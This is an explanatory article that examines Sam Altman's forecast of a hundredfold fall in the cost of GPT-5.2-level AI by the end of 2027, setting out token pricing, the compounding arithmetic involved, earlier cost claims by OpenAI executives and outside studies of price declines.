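# Sam Altman's forecast that GPT-5.2-level AI will cost 100 times less by the end of 2027

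## What Altman forecast and what it would require

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast in January 2026 that artificial intelligence at the level of GPT-5.2 would cost at least 100 times less by the end of 2027. GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, was OpenAI's leading model at the time. It is a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out longer jobs on a computer. Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, pay for it by subscription. Software developers connect their own programs to it through an application programming interface (API) and pay according to how much text they send and receive.

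The forecast matters most to developers, especially those who build agents. An agent is a program in which a model works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database, often without human supervision. One job can take hundreds of calls to the model, and each call adds to the bill. For a firm that runs many agents, whether the business is viable can depend on the price of those calls.

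### The question and the answer

Altman gave the forecast in a live question session for developers who build on OpenAI's models. Benzinga, a financial news outlet, reported beforehand that he would stream it on YouTube on a Monday at 4 p.m. Pacific time to try a new format, and that he had asked developers for questions. Going by Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026), published three days later, that Monday was 26 January 2026. It was already the morning of the 27th in Asia, and some accounts give that date.

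The fullest account of the exchange is the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *"We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection"* (2026). The question came from the chief technology officer of a company identified in the transcript as Unifi, which automates "go-to-market" work (finding customers and selling to them). The company wanted AI that is always on, but cost was the limiting factor in running millions to hundreds of millions of agents for its clients. The executive reminded Altman of his phrase about intelligence "too cheap to meter" and asked what he expected from small models and how far costs would fall for developers over the coming months or years.

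In Wallstreetcn's version of the exchange, Altman replied that by the end of 2027 OpenAI should be able to supply intelligence equal to GPT-5.2 or better at a cost at least 100 times lower.

That transcript is a translation back from Chinese. The "Ultraman" in its headline is Altman, since Chinese writers often use the same characters for both names. The transcript is a fair guide to the order of the exchange but not to his exact words. A better source for his wording is Stellar Moments' *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), an unsigned English summary of the 59-minute recording, which puts the phrase "at least 100x less" in quotation marks. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, paraphrased him more loosely, writing that models as good as the GPT-5.2 family might be "roughly 100 times cheaper to run" by the same date.

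The three accounts agree on the factor, the date and the model. They disagree about whether 100 is a minimum or a round figure, but "at least" is better supported because it appears in both of the longer accounts of the session. They also leave some doubt about whose costs would fall. "Cheaper to run" suggests OpenAI's own costs, but the executive had asked about developers' costs.

Altman immediately qualified the forecast by saying that customers were increasingly asking OpenAI for faster output rather than lower prices. In Wallstreetcn's account, he was content with the company's record on cost and pointed to its progress since o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model. But he said OpenAI had given little thought to delivering the same output in a hundredth of the time, perhaps at a much higher price, which he believed many customers would want. He called cost and speed very different problems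 and said OpenAI had to work out how to balance them. If the market wanted lower costs and OpenAI pushed hard for them, he said, costs could fall a very long way. Stellar Moments also reports this contrast and adds that OpenAI had so far invested less in speed.

So the forecast is partly conditional. OpenAI could miss the number and say that its customers had preferred speed, without contradicting anything Altman told the audience. This weakens the forecast more as a promise than as a prediction, because Altman named a figure and a date before he named the conditions, and he presumably had some view of what the market would want when he picked the figure.

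He made one other remark about cost that evening, in answer to a question about economic inequality. Stellar Moments quotes him as saying that by the end of 2026, a good idea and "a hundred or a thousand dollars of inference" (running a trained model) would produce software that had once taken a team a year. Here Altman was pricing a finished piece of work, but he gave no such unit for the hundredfold forecast.

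### What customers pay for

Developers pay for AI models by the token, a short piece of text that is about three quarters of an English word on average. Companies quote prices per million tokens. The list price is what a company publicly charges developers, with one rate for input tokens (the instructions, documents and earlier conversation that a developer sends) and a higher one for output tokens (what the model writes). OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), gives a list price of $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, or $1.75/$14 for short. OpenAI charges 90 per cent less for cached input, which is text that the developer sent recently and the system can reuse. It also sells GPT-5.2 Pro, a version for difficult questions, at twelve times the standard rates.

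A blended price combines the two rates by assuming a typical mix of input and output. With three input tokens for every output token, GPT-5.2's blended price is (3 × $1.75 + $14) ÷ 4, or about $4.81 per million tokens. This mix is a convention, and real workloads range from far more input-heavy to far more output-heavy.

| | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 at launch | $1.75 | $0.175 | $14 | $4.81 |
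| One hundredth of that | $0.0175 | $0.00175 | $0.14 | $0.048 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro at launch | $21 | none | $168 | $57.75 |
| One hundredth of that | $0.21 | none | $1.68 | $0.58 |

At $14 per million output tokens, a dollar buys about 54,000 words of model output, the length of a short novel. At 14 cents, it buys about 5.4 million words. The difference matters more at the scale the executive had in mind. If each agent processed a million tokens a day in the three-to-one mix, a million agents would cost $4.8 million a day at GPT-5.2's launch price and $48,000 at a hundredth of that price. The token count is invented, but whether a sales department might buy such a product depends on a figure of this kind.

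List prices are an unreliable guide to what users actually spend, mainly because of reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.2 generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI bills these hidden tokens as output. A setting called reasoning effort controls how many the model generates. GPT-5.2 added a fifth and highest level, "xhigh", for tasks where quality matters most. At GPT-5.2's list prices, a request with 10,000 tokens of input and a 2,000-token answer costs about 4.6 cents without reasoning. If the model first generates 20,000 reasoning tokens, the same request costs about 33 cents, seven times as much.

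Failure adds to the bill as well. A model that gets a job right half the time needs two attempts on average for each success; one that gets it right 80 per cent of the time needs 1.25. Cost per task takes in all of this:

*cost per task = price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per success*

OpenAI itself argues for a measure of this kind in *Building abundant intelligence*. The company says the right measure is "the cost of a successful outcome", which includes retries, errors, and the time and human oversight a job needs.

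GPT-5.2's launch shows that price per token and cost per task can move in opposite directions. OpenAI charged 40 per cent more per token for it than for GPT-5.1, which cost $1.25/$10. But the company reported that on several tests of agents, GPT-5.2 cost less to reach a given level of quality because it needed fewer tokens. Assuming the same mix of input and output, it must have used less than about 71 per cent as many tokens as GPT-5.1 (1 ÷ 1.4). OpenAI did not publish the figures behind this claim at launch and had an interest in justifying the higher price, but the claim is plausible. If it is correct, list prices rose 40 per cent in December 2025 while some customers paid less per task.

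Serving cost is what OpenAI itself spends on chips, electricity and data centres to run the model. The list price is serving cost plus a margin, and the margin can change, so the two can fall at different rates. If half of GPT-5.2's launch price were margin, for example, OpenAI could cut the price a hundredfold by giving up the margin and reducing its serving cost only fiftyfold. It could also reduce its serving cost a hundredfold and leave the price unchanged. Outsiders can see the price but can only estimate the serving cost.

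### The required pace

From the town hall to 31 December 2027 is 704 days. If costs fall at a steady rate over that time and end at a hundredth of where they began, then after *t* days they have fallen by a factor of

100^(*t*/704)

Setting *t* to 365 gives a fall of about 10.9 times in one year. That is slightly faster than the tenfold yearly fall that, according to The AI Corner, Altman gave The Times as a general rule. Counting from the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 allows 750 days and lowers the required pace to about 9.4 times a year. The target is a hundredth of the launch price whichever starting date is used.

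Some people quote falling costs as a factor per year and others as a halving time, and it helps to be able to move between the two. If costs fall by a factor *F* each year, they halve every

12 × log 2 ÷ log *F* months

To meet the forecast, costs must fall by a factor of 10.9 a year, which means halving every 3.5 months, or falling about 18 per cent every month for 23 months. By comparison, costs that fall twofold a year halve every 12 months, those that fall fourfold halve every 6 months, and those that fall tenfold halve every 3.6 months. In general, costs that halve every *h* months fall by a factor of 2^(12/*h*) each year.

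| Date | Days since the town hall | Required fall | GPT-5.2-level list price on the steady path | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2026 | 0 | none | $1.75/$14 | $4.81 |
| 22 September 2026 | 239 | 4.8 times | $0.37/$2.93 | $1.01 |
| 6 December 2026 | 314 | 7.8 times | $0.22/$1.80 | $0.62 |
| 30 June 2027 | 520 | 30 times | $0.058/$0.47 | $0.16 |
| 31 December 2027 | 704 | 100 times | $0.0175/$0.14 | $0.048 |

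Real prices stay flat for months and then drop when a company releases a new model or reprices an old one, so being somewhat behind this curve on a given day means little. A large shortfall matters more, because the pace needed to catch up rises quickly. If costs had fallen only threefold by 6 December 2026, the remaining 33-fold cut would have to happen in 390 days, a pace of about 27-fold a year. If costs had not fallen at all by that date, the required pace would be 74-fold a year, which means halving about every two months.

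Whether Altman meant "at least" or "roughly" 100 times makes little difference to how fast costs must fall. By the same arithmetic, a total cut of 80 times, which most people would accept as roughly 100, would still require costs to fall by a factor of 9.7 a year. Even a cut of 50 times, half of what Altman forecast, would require a factor of 7.6 a year.

### What the forecast leaves open

Altman gave a factor and a date but did not say which cost would fall. It could be the list price, the cost per task or the serving cost. The setting suggests he meant what customers pay, since the executive was a customer who had asked about costs for developers and would gain from lower serving costs only if OpenAI passed the saving on. IT Brief UK's phrase "cheaper to run" could mean serving cost, but it could as easily mean a developer's cost of running an agent. If Altman did mean serving cost, the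 forecast is almost impossible to check, because nobody outside OpenAI could test a claim that it had come true.

Of the other two, cost per task determines whether millions of agents are affordable. A hundredfold cut in cost per task can be easier or harder to achieve than the same cut in list price, depending on how many tokens the model uses. Cost per task falls 100-fold if the price per token falls 25-fold and the model needs a quarter of the tokens, but it falls only 25-fold if the price falls 100-fold and a small model needs four times the tokens. The second case matters because the executive asked specifically about small models, which may well need more reasoning or more attempts to match a larger one.

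The forecast could apply only to OpenAI's models or to any company's. Altman spoke about what OpenAI would be able to provide, which points to the narrower reading. But a developer who wants GPT-5.2-level work for a hundredth of the price will hardly care which company sells it. Several companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Any firm with suitable chips can run such a model and sell access to it, and competition among those firms pushes the price towards the cost of running it. The wider reading is always at least as easy to satisfy, and may be much easier, because the cheapest suitable model from any company, including OpenAI, can never cost more than OpenAI's cheapest. If a hundredfold cut came entirely from OpenAI's rivals, it would support Altman's view of where the technology was going but would not reflect well on OpenAI's pricing.

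"GPT-5.2-level" is the vaguest part of the forecast. One way to define it is to choose a score that GPT-5.2 reached on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and track the price of the cheapest model that also reaches it. The answer depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.2 scored 100 per cent on a 2025 high-school mathematics competition and 53 per cent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and a cheap model could match the first score long before it came near the second. For prose, GPT-5.2's level is a fairly low bar. In the same town hall, Altman conceded that it wrote less well than the older GPT-4.5 ("I think we just screwed that up", in Tech Newsday's report), because OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding.

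The cost of a single benchmark can also fall enormously when the starting point is wasteful. OpenAI said at the launch that GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of puzzles, at roughly 390 times less than it had cost a preview of its o3 model to score 87 per cent a year earlier. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the cost per task at about $4,500 for the o3 preview and $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro. On that one test, the cost fell by far more than Altman's factor of 100 in half the time he allowed. Another hundredfold cut would bring it to about 12 cents per task, but a repeat is unlikely. The $4,500 was what OpenAI had been willing to spend to set a record, and no ordinary customer would have paid it. GPT-5.2 launched as a commercial product at a price customers were already paying, so there is less obvious waste to remove.

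The comparison also depends on reasoning effort. OpenAI obtained nearly all of its published GPT-5.2 scores at maximum effort, and lower settings cost less but perform worse. Either setting is a legitimate baseline, provided that the score and the cost come from the same one. Using maximum effort as the baseline means a cheaper model must match a higher score, but it also allows a larger budget, because the target is a hundredth of a higher cost. Comparing the cost of GPT-5.2 at maximum effort with the cost of a model that only matches it at medium effort would overstate the fall in cost.

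There is only thin evidence about which setting Altman had in mind. In Wallstreetcn's transcript he speaks of intelligence equal to "GPT-5.2x or higher", but no model has that name. The "x" may stand for the whole range of GPT-5.2 versions, as IT Brief UK took it, or it may be a confusion with "GPT 5.x", a phrase Altman used elsewhere in the session for OpenAI's future models. Or he may have said "GPT-5.2 x-high", the top reasoning effort, and "x-high" became "x or higher" in translation into Chinese and back. This last explanation is a guess, but it is the only one of the three that accounts for both the "x" and the "or higher". If it is right, Altman meant GPT-5.2 at its best and most expensive, and a cheap model that matched GPT-5.2 only at everyday settings would not fulfil the forecast.

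Depending on how these choices are combined, the forecast can be very easy or very hard to satisfy. It is easiest if any company's model counts, the test is a single benchmark on which cheap models already do well, and the starting cost is high, such as that of GPT-5.2 Pro at high effort. A model priced at $0.21/$1.68 would then be enough, if it used no more tokens than Pro. The forecast is hardest to satisfy if OpenAI itself has to sell a model at $0.0175/$0.14 that equals GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort across the full range of tests without using more tokens. The price targets alone differ by a factor of twelve, which is more than a year of progress at the required pace.

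The reading that best fits the exchange lies between them. The executive wanted to know what it would cost to have agents do a great deal of work, and Altman answered with what OpenAI expected to offer. On that reading, the forecast is about the cost per task of using OpenAI's models to match GPT-5.2's quality across a range of tasks it could do. A job that cost a developer a dollar in January 2026 would have to cost a cent by the end of 2027.

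## What Altman and OpenAI have said about falling costs before and since

Altman has talked about the falling cost of AI for years, usually citing a number. He can see figures that outsiders cannot, such as what OpenAI spends to run each model and how many tokens its customers use for each job. He also has reasons to pick flattering ones, since OpenAI sells access to its models and has to persuade investors to pay for its data centres. He and his colleagues rarely publish the calculations behind their numbers, but anyone can check their claims about prices against public list prices.

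### The tenfold rule

In February 2025, Altman wrote in a blog post called *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". His remark to The Times, which The AI Corner reported in 2026, dates from the same month, since he recorded the podcast a week after OpenAI released its Deep Research tool. He added in the podcast that the cost starts to fall once someone has achieved that level of AI, and that it had fallen a hundredfold over the previous two years.

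The January 2026 forecast is this rule applied for another two years. Over the 750 days from GPT-5.2's launch to the end of 2027, a tenfold yearly fall compounds to 10^(750/365), or about 113-fold. Counting from the town hall instead gives about 85-fold. Altman could therefore have reached "at least 100" from the rule alone, without special knowledge of coming chips or small models. The forecast may rest on such knowledge, but nothing he said that evening shows that it does. If it doesn't, the forecast is only as reliable as the rule.

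Altman often compares the rule with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months. At that pace, costs would fall only about 2.4-fold between the town hall and the end of 2027. The comparison shows how large his claim is but is not evidence for it. Companies could plan around Moore's law because chipmakers had kept it going for decades, whereas GPT-4 was less than two years old when Altman wrote his post.

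### One price cut, described twice

As evidence for the rule, Altman cited the fall in price from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. In the passage of the post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Altman put the drop in the price per token at about 150 times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has compiled blended prices for these models as part of a study of falling prices:

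| Model | Date | Blended price per million tokens | Fall from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | none |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 5 times |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | 144 times |
| GPT-4o, newer version | August 2024 | $4.38 | 8.6 times |

Altman's figure is wrong for the model he named but about right for GPT-4o mini, a much smaller model that OpenAI released two months later. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, the input price fell 200-fold, from $30 to 15 cents, and the output price fell 100-fold, from $60 to 60 cents. He may have averaged the two ratios to get 150.

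The choice of model changes the conclusion a good deal. A fivefold fall in 14 months is about fourfold a year, or only 16-fold over two years, while a 144-fold fall in 16 months is about fortyfold a year. The right rate depends on whether GPT-4o mini was as good as GPT-4, and the evidence is mixed. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o mini ranks above GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and it scored 48 per cent against GPT-4's 23 per cent on hard mathematics problems. But it fell short of GPT-4's 86 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

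Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, made a similar claim in March 2026 at Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. According to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026), he said that GPT-4 had cost $60 per million output tokens and that its successor, GPT-4o, now cost 60 cents. The 60-cent price is actually that of GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's lowest blended price in Epoch AI's data is $4.38, and its output price must be at least that high unless its input price is higher than its output price.

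Taylor's 100-fold and Altman's 150-fold figures describe the same price cut, but Taylor counted only output, so together they are one piece of evidence for a fast decline. That evidence is old, because OpenAI had made the whole cut by July 2024, more than a year and a half before Taylor spoke. Taylor also said that quality had improved by 50 per cent on "human evaluation benchmarks". If he meant HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, this is impossible, because GPT-4 scored 67 per cent and a 50 per cent improvement would take the score above 100.

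Taylor also runs Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, and he used the figure to argue that the price of handling a customer's call would fall towards one cent. Such a call can now cost a mobile operator €10. Most of the saving would come from replacing people with software, not from software getting cheaper.

### Five years of tenfold falls

Altman applied the rule to a longer period in July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation. Nick Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says* that Altman said OpenAI had made a unit of intelligence more than ten times cheaper every year for five years. Altman did not define the unit.

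Taken literally, the claim implies that costs have fallen more than 100,000-fold since 2020. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at that time, cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021, and a hundred-thousandth of that is 0.06 cents. In October 2024, the cheapest model in Epoch AI's data that matched GPT-3 on MMLU cost 7 cents per million tokens, about 860 times less than GPT-3 three years earlier. That is a 10.5-fold fall per year, so Altman's yearly rate was about right for this one fairly low level of performance over those three years, though not necessarily over five.

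Altman was less accurate in crediting OpenAI with the fall. The 7-cent model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, is Google's. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cost 26 cents, about 230 times less than GPT-3's $60 price 32 months earlier, which is a 7.7-fold fall each year. If the cost of GPT-5.2-level AI fell at that pace from the town hall onwards, it would be about 52 times lower by the end of 2027, roughly half the reduction he forecast. The difference between 7.7-fold and 10.5-fold a year matters because it compounds.

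Some of OpenAI's price cuts involved no new model. In Metacast's *Sam Altman*, a recording of a talk to young founders in mid-2025, Altman said that o3, then the company's main reasoning model, had cost five times as much a week earlier. This is the clearest of his examples because the model stayed the same, so there is no dispute about whether its quality changed. However, a single cut doesn't show how often OpenAI can repeat it. OpenAI apparently still had some margin afterwards. That August, Altman told a group of reporters, "We're profitable on inference" (Willison, 2025).

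### The thousandfold claim

Altman made his largest claim about falling costs in March 2026, less than two months after the town hall, at BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington. He said that getting the same answer to a hard problem cost about 1,000 times less with GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's newest model, than with o1, its first reasoning model (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). He said this drop took 16 months, then added that he might be a little off. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December, so the interval was 15 to 18 months.

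Under Altman's own rule, costs would fall at most about 32-fold in that time. List prices fell much less. OpenAI charged $15/$60 for o1 and $2.50/$15 for GPT-5.4, so input became six times cheaper and output four times cheaper. If the claim is about what customers pay, GPT-5.4 must have needed between 170 and 250 times fewer tokens per correct answer. The higher figure is more relevant because reasoning output makes up most of the bill for a hard problem.

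Suppose o1 generated 50,000 tokens on such a problem, for $3. A thousandth of that is 0.3 cents, which buys 200 tokens from GPT-5.4, or about 150 words. That is enough to state an answer but leaves very little room to work one out.

The claim is easier to believe if it includes failed attempts. If o1 solved a problem once in 25 tries, and GPT-5.4 solves it every time with a tenth of the tokens per try and at a quarter of the price per token, the total saving is 25 × 10 × 4, or 1,000-fold. This example is hypothetical, but it shows how much the saving depends on the problem chosen. If o1 had solved the problem on its first try, the saving would be only 40-fold. An average over many problems would settle the question, but Altman didn't give one.

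He may instead have meant OpenAI's own costs. The question was about electricity, and he had just said he was hoping for "a miracle" in how much work models do per watt. He gave part of the credit to the engineers who write low-level code for the chips and those who design power systems and data centres, whose work reduces serving cost. This reading also has a problem, because if GPT-5.4 used a tenth of the tokens, the serving cost of each token must have fallen 100-fold, while the output price fell only fourfold. Had OpenAI sold o1 at cost, it would now be spending 60 cents to produce output that it sold for $15, a margin of 96 per cent. In April, at a conference held by the payments company Stripe (*A conversation with Sam Altman*), Altman said that huge margins would be hard to sustain in AI and that he would accept low ones indefinitely if OpenAI could keep growing fast, which does not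 sound like a description of a business with margins that high.

Much of the thousandfold drop in cost could also come from a wasteful starting point. OpenAI's 390-fold saving on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was measured from a record attempt that cost thousands of dollars per task, and starting from an early reasoning model run at maximum effort would similarly make the drop look larger.

Altman does not seem to treat the figure as typical. At the town hall he cited progress since o1-preview, but he forecast only a hundredfold drop over the next 23 months. If he had expected the pace since o1 to continue, he could have forecast a much larger drop.

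At the BlackRock session, Altman also said that China was ahead on the "cheapest inference usage for a two generation earlier model". GPT-5.2 will be at least two generations old by the end of 2027, so a Chinese model may well be the cheapest way to get work of its quality. Altman also warned that if OpenAI did not have enough computing capacity, it would be unable to meet demand or "the price gets really high". During a shortage, the cost of serving a model can keep falling without lowering the price customers pay.

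### From the price of tokens to the price of results

The shortage came up repeatedly in the following months. At the Stripe conference, Altman called recent efficiency gains "incredible" without giving a figure, and said that demand rises more than proportionally as the price of intelligence drops. In June he told an audience at Stanford that computing power would in some sense stay scarce as long as AI kept improving, according to a Chinese report by Li Jia, *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*.

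The same month, Morales (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*, reported that overspending on AI had become a running joke. Spending can rise even if the tenfold rule holds, because a customer whose price falls tenfold and whose use grows twentyfold pays twice as much. Total spending therefore can't be used to test the forecast. It does suggest that OpenAI, which had more demand than it could serve, was under little pressure to cut prices quickly.

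By August OpenAI was putting its case in different terms. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, argued that what counts is "useful intelligence per dollar". She gave the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, which had set a new high on an index of coding tests with 54 per cent fewer output tokens than another leading model. At equal prices per token, its output would be about 2.2 times cheaper. But Friar was comparing two companies' models at one moment, so the figure doesn't show how costs change over time, and the article gives no yearly rate of decline.

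OpenAI had also begun letting some large customers pay only when the AI completed a task, such as handling a support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

Altman explained his thinking on this in October, in an interview with Stripe's co-founder John Collison. The podcast page, Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), lists the last part of the conversation as "Token pricing is fake". Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese translation of excerpts, gives the argument. Altman strongly dislikes billing by the token, and OpenAI had planned to charge a single price per task instead for its next generation of models. Customers objected because they did not trust a price they could not break down, and they preferred to pay by the token even if a model ran up the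 bill with needless ones.

This supports reading the forecast as one about cost per task, since Altman evidently thinks customers are really buying completed tasks. But the customers had a point too, because a price per token is public and can be compared from year to year, whereas outsiders could check very little if OpenAI privately negotiated a price for each kind of task.

Altman came closest to restating the forecast in the same interview. In Huxiu's version, he said he believed OpenAI could become ten times more efficient every year at turning computing power into useful results. OpenAI had spent about $10 million on computing for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Altman bet that within a year of that proof, the company could produce it again for a hundredth of that amount, or about $100,000.

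A hundredfold drop in one year is much faster than the tenfold drop he had just mentioned, and Altman's account of the project explains most of the difference. OpenAI had deliberately set no limit on its mathematics spending for a week. Its researchers did not yet know whether to use the smartest model or a lesser one, how many copies to run, or how long each should work. Once they had learned this, later proofs cost far less on average. Most of the saving in Altman's bet would come from not repeating this trial and error, and the bet would mean little if the later model had seen the first proof in its training data.

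Altman did not mention GPT-5.2 or the end of 2027 in those excerpts, and he does not appear to have repeated or withdrawn the hundredfold forecast since January. At his October rate of a tenfold fall per year, costs would fall about 15-fold in the 428 days from the interview to 31 December 2027. To reach 100-fold by then at that rate, the cost of GPT-5.2-level work must already have fallen nearly sevenfold by late October 2026.

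Putting the claims on a yearly basis shows how little they agree:

| Date | Speaker | What became cheaper | Claimed fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Altman | A given level of AI | 10 times a year | 10 times |
| February 2025 | Altman | A token, GPT-4 to "GPT-4o" | 150 times in about 16 months | about 40 times |
| July 2025 | Altman | A "unit of intelligence" | over 10 times a year for five years | over 10 times |
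| March 2026 | Taylor | An output token, GPT-4 to "GPT-4o" | 100 times in 18 months | about 22 times |
| March 2026 | Altman | An answer to a hard problem | 1,000 times in about 16 months | about 180 times |
| October 2026 | Altman | Useful results from computing power | 10 times a year, expected | 10 times |
| October 2026 | Altman | One mathematical proof | 100 times in a year, expected | 100 times |

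The rates in the table range from 10 to 180 and measure different things, as the third column shows. Each of the highest rates comes from a single example that the speaker chose. Altman gave the tenfold rate as a general rule in February 2025 and was still using it 20 months later, and he has better information about OpenAI's costs than anyone outside the company. It is reasonable to conclude that costs are falling fast and that OpenAI expects them to fall about tenfold a year. But nobody at the company has published a series of costs for a fixed set of tasks, so the tenfold rate remains an expectation. The public prices of OpenAI's models since GPT-4 are consistent with a fall of anywhere from fourfold to fortyfold a year, depending on whether GPT-4o mini counts as equal to GPT-4.

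## Studies of the price per token at a fixed level of performance

OpenAI has not published a series of prices at a fixed level of performance, but outside researchers have built such series from public list prices and benchmark scores. They track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score at each date. Their estimates of the yearly fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold. The researchers mostly agree about what companies charged, but their estimates differ because they held different things constant and used data from different years.

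### How the method works

The best-known example is the study that Epoch AI published in March 2025. Its researchers began by choosing a benchmark and a score on it. They used scores at which some model had beaten every earlier one, such as GPT-4's 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They then went through the models in order of release and kept one only if it reached the score and cost less than every earlier model that had done so. Finally, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these record-low prices:

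log(price) = *a* − *b* × (years since the first model)

A price that falls by the same factor every year plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms, the yearly factor is e^*b*, where *b* is the line's slope per year. The prices are blended three to one. The researchers required at least four record-setting models to report a trend.

The series for GPT-4 Turbo's level on GPQA Diamond, which is 50 per cent, has six:

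| Model | Date | Score | Blended price | Fall from GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | none |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53% | $7.50 | 2 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 56% | $6.00 | 2.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 50% | $3.50 | 4.3 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, newer version | September 2024 | 61% | $2.19 | 6.8 times |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | 125 times |

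The price fell 125-fold in the 403 days between the first and last models, or about 79-fold a year. A line fitted to all six models gives *b* = 3.85, or about 47-fold a year. The fitted rate is lower because prices fell much more slowly before the last step.

That last step, to Microsoft's small open-weight model Phi 4, accounts for most of the result. Without Phi 4, the line through the other five models gives a fall of about 8-fold a year. Altman's forecast requires 10.9-fold a year. The same analysis would have found a rate below that in November 2024 and four times the required rate a month later.

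### From 9-fold to 900-fold

Epoch AI repeated the procedure for six benchmarks and a range of scores. Depending on the benchmark and score, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year.

The measured fall in price depends on the test used, even when the model to be matched stays the same. Fitting the same line to Epoch AI's published prices shows the price of GPT-4-level performance falling about 16-fold a year on MMLU, 37-fold on the HumanEval programming problems and 75-fold on Chatbot Arena. All three rates exceed the pace Altman's forecast requires, but over its 704 days the slowest would compound to about 210-fold and the fastest to about 4,100-fold.

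The 900-fold figure appears to come from GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, where the published prices give a fall of about 880-fold a year. That rate needs particular care because it is extrapolated from only four models over seven months. In that time the price fell about 63-fold, from $7.50 for GPT-4o to 12 cents for Phi 4, and it would have fallen 880-fold only if it had kept falling at the same speed for a full year. At 900-fold a year, GPT-5.2-level tokens would be about 500,000 times cheaper by the end of 2027, which nobody has forecast.

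Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist. When its researchers dropped data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. They read this as a recent acceleration. It could also have been a temporary burst, in which several companies released good small models within a few months and achieved savings that would otherwise have been spread over a longer period.

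Epoch AI has since become more cautious. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter article it published in February, estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. A footnote calls the 2025 study less than ideal evidence because it left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to companies training for the tests. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new headline figure of 13-fold a year, but this measures the cost of completing tasks instead of the price of tokens. The 2025 rates are therefore best treated as a record of how prices fell for non-reasoning models in 2023 and 2024.

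The two 2026 figures give different results for Altman's forecast. From the town hall to the end of 2027, a price drop of 5-fold a year compounds to 22-fold and one of 10-fold a year to 85-fold, both short of the 100-fold drop he forecast. A drop of 13-fold a year compounds to about 141-fold, which would exceed it.

### Cheaper technology or thinner margins

Some of these price falls may have come from thinner profit margins rather than lower serving costs. Epoch AI looked for evidence of this but found nothing clear. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, suspected that competition had played a large part in the falls.

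To separate the two causes, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues repeated the cheapest-model analysis with only open-weight models in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, because competition between hosts should keep those models' prices close to serving cost. They grouped models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and took the lowest price that any host charged. Prices fell 7- to 28-fold a year, with a geometric mean of 11.8-fold. When they included closed models, prices fell much faster for the better models, as in Epoch AI's results.

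They concluded that most of the 100-fold to 1,000-fold yearly price declines probably came from competition and other non-technical causes. This matters for projections because sellers can give up their margins only once, while engineers can keep finding efficiencies. By mid-2025, the price decline across all models in their data was already slowing towards the rate for open-weight models.

Their average is only just above the required pace. At that rate, costs would fall about 117-fold by the end of 2027. The average may slightly understate the fall that customers saw, because they used the prices hosts charged in 2025 for both old and new models. They did this to exclude savings from better chips, but customers benefit from those savings too.

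A second calculation gave a much lower rate, with prices falling only 3- to 4-fold a year. It used one regression on all open-weight models with mid-range MMLU-Pro scores, adjusted for the score, rather than following only the cheapest models. Input prices also fell almost twice as fast as output prices. The slower fall in output prices makes cheap GPT-5.2-level reasoning harder to achieve, because OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output.

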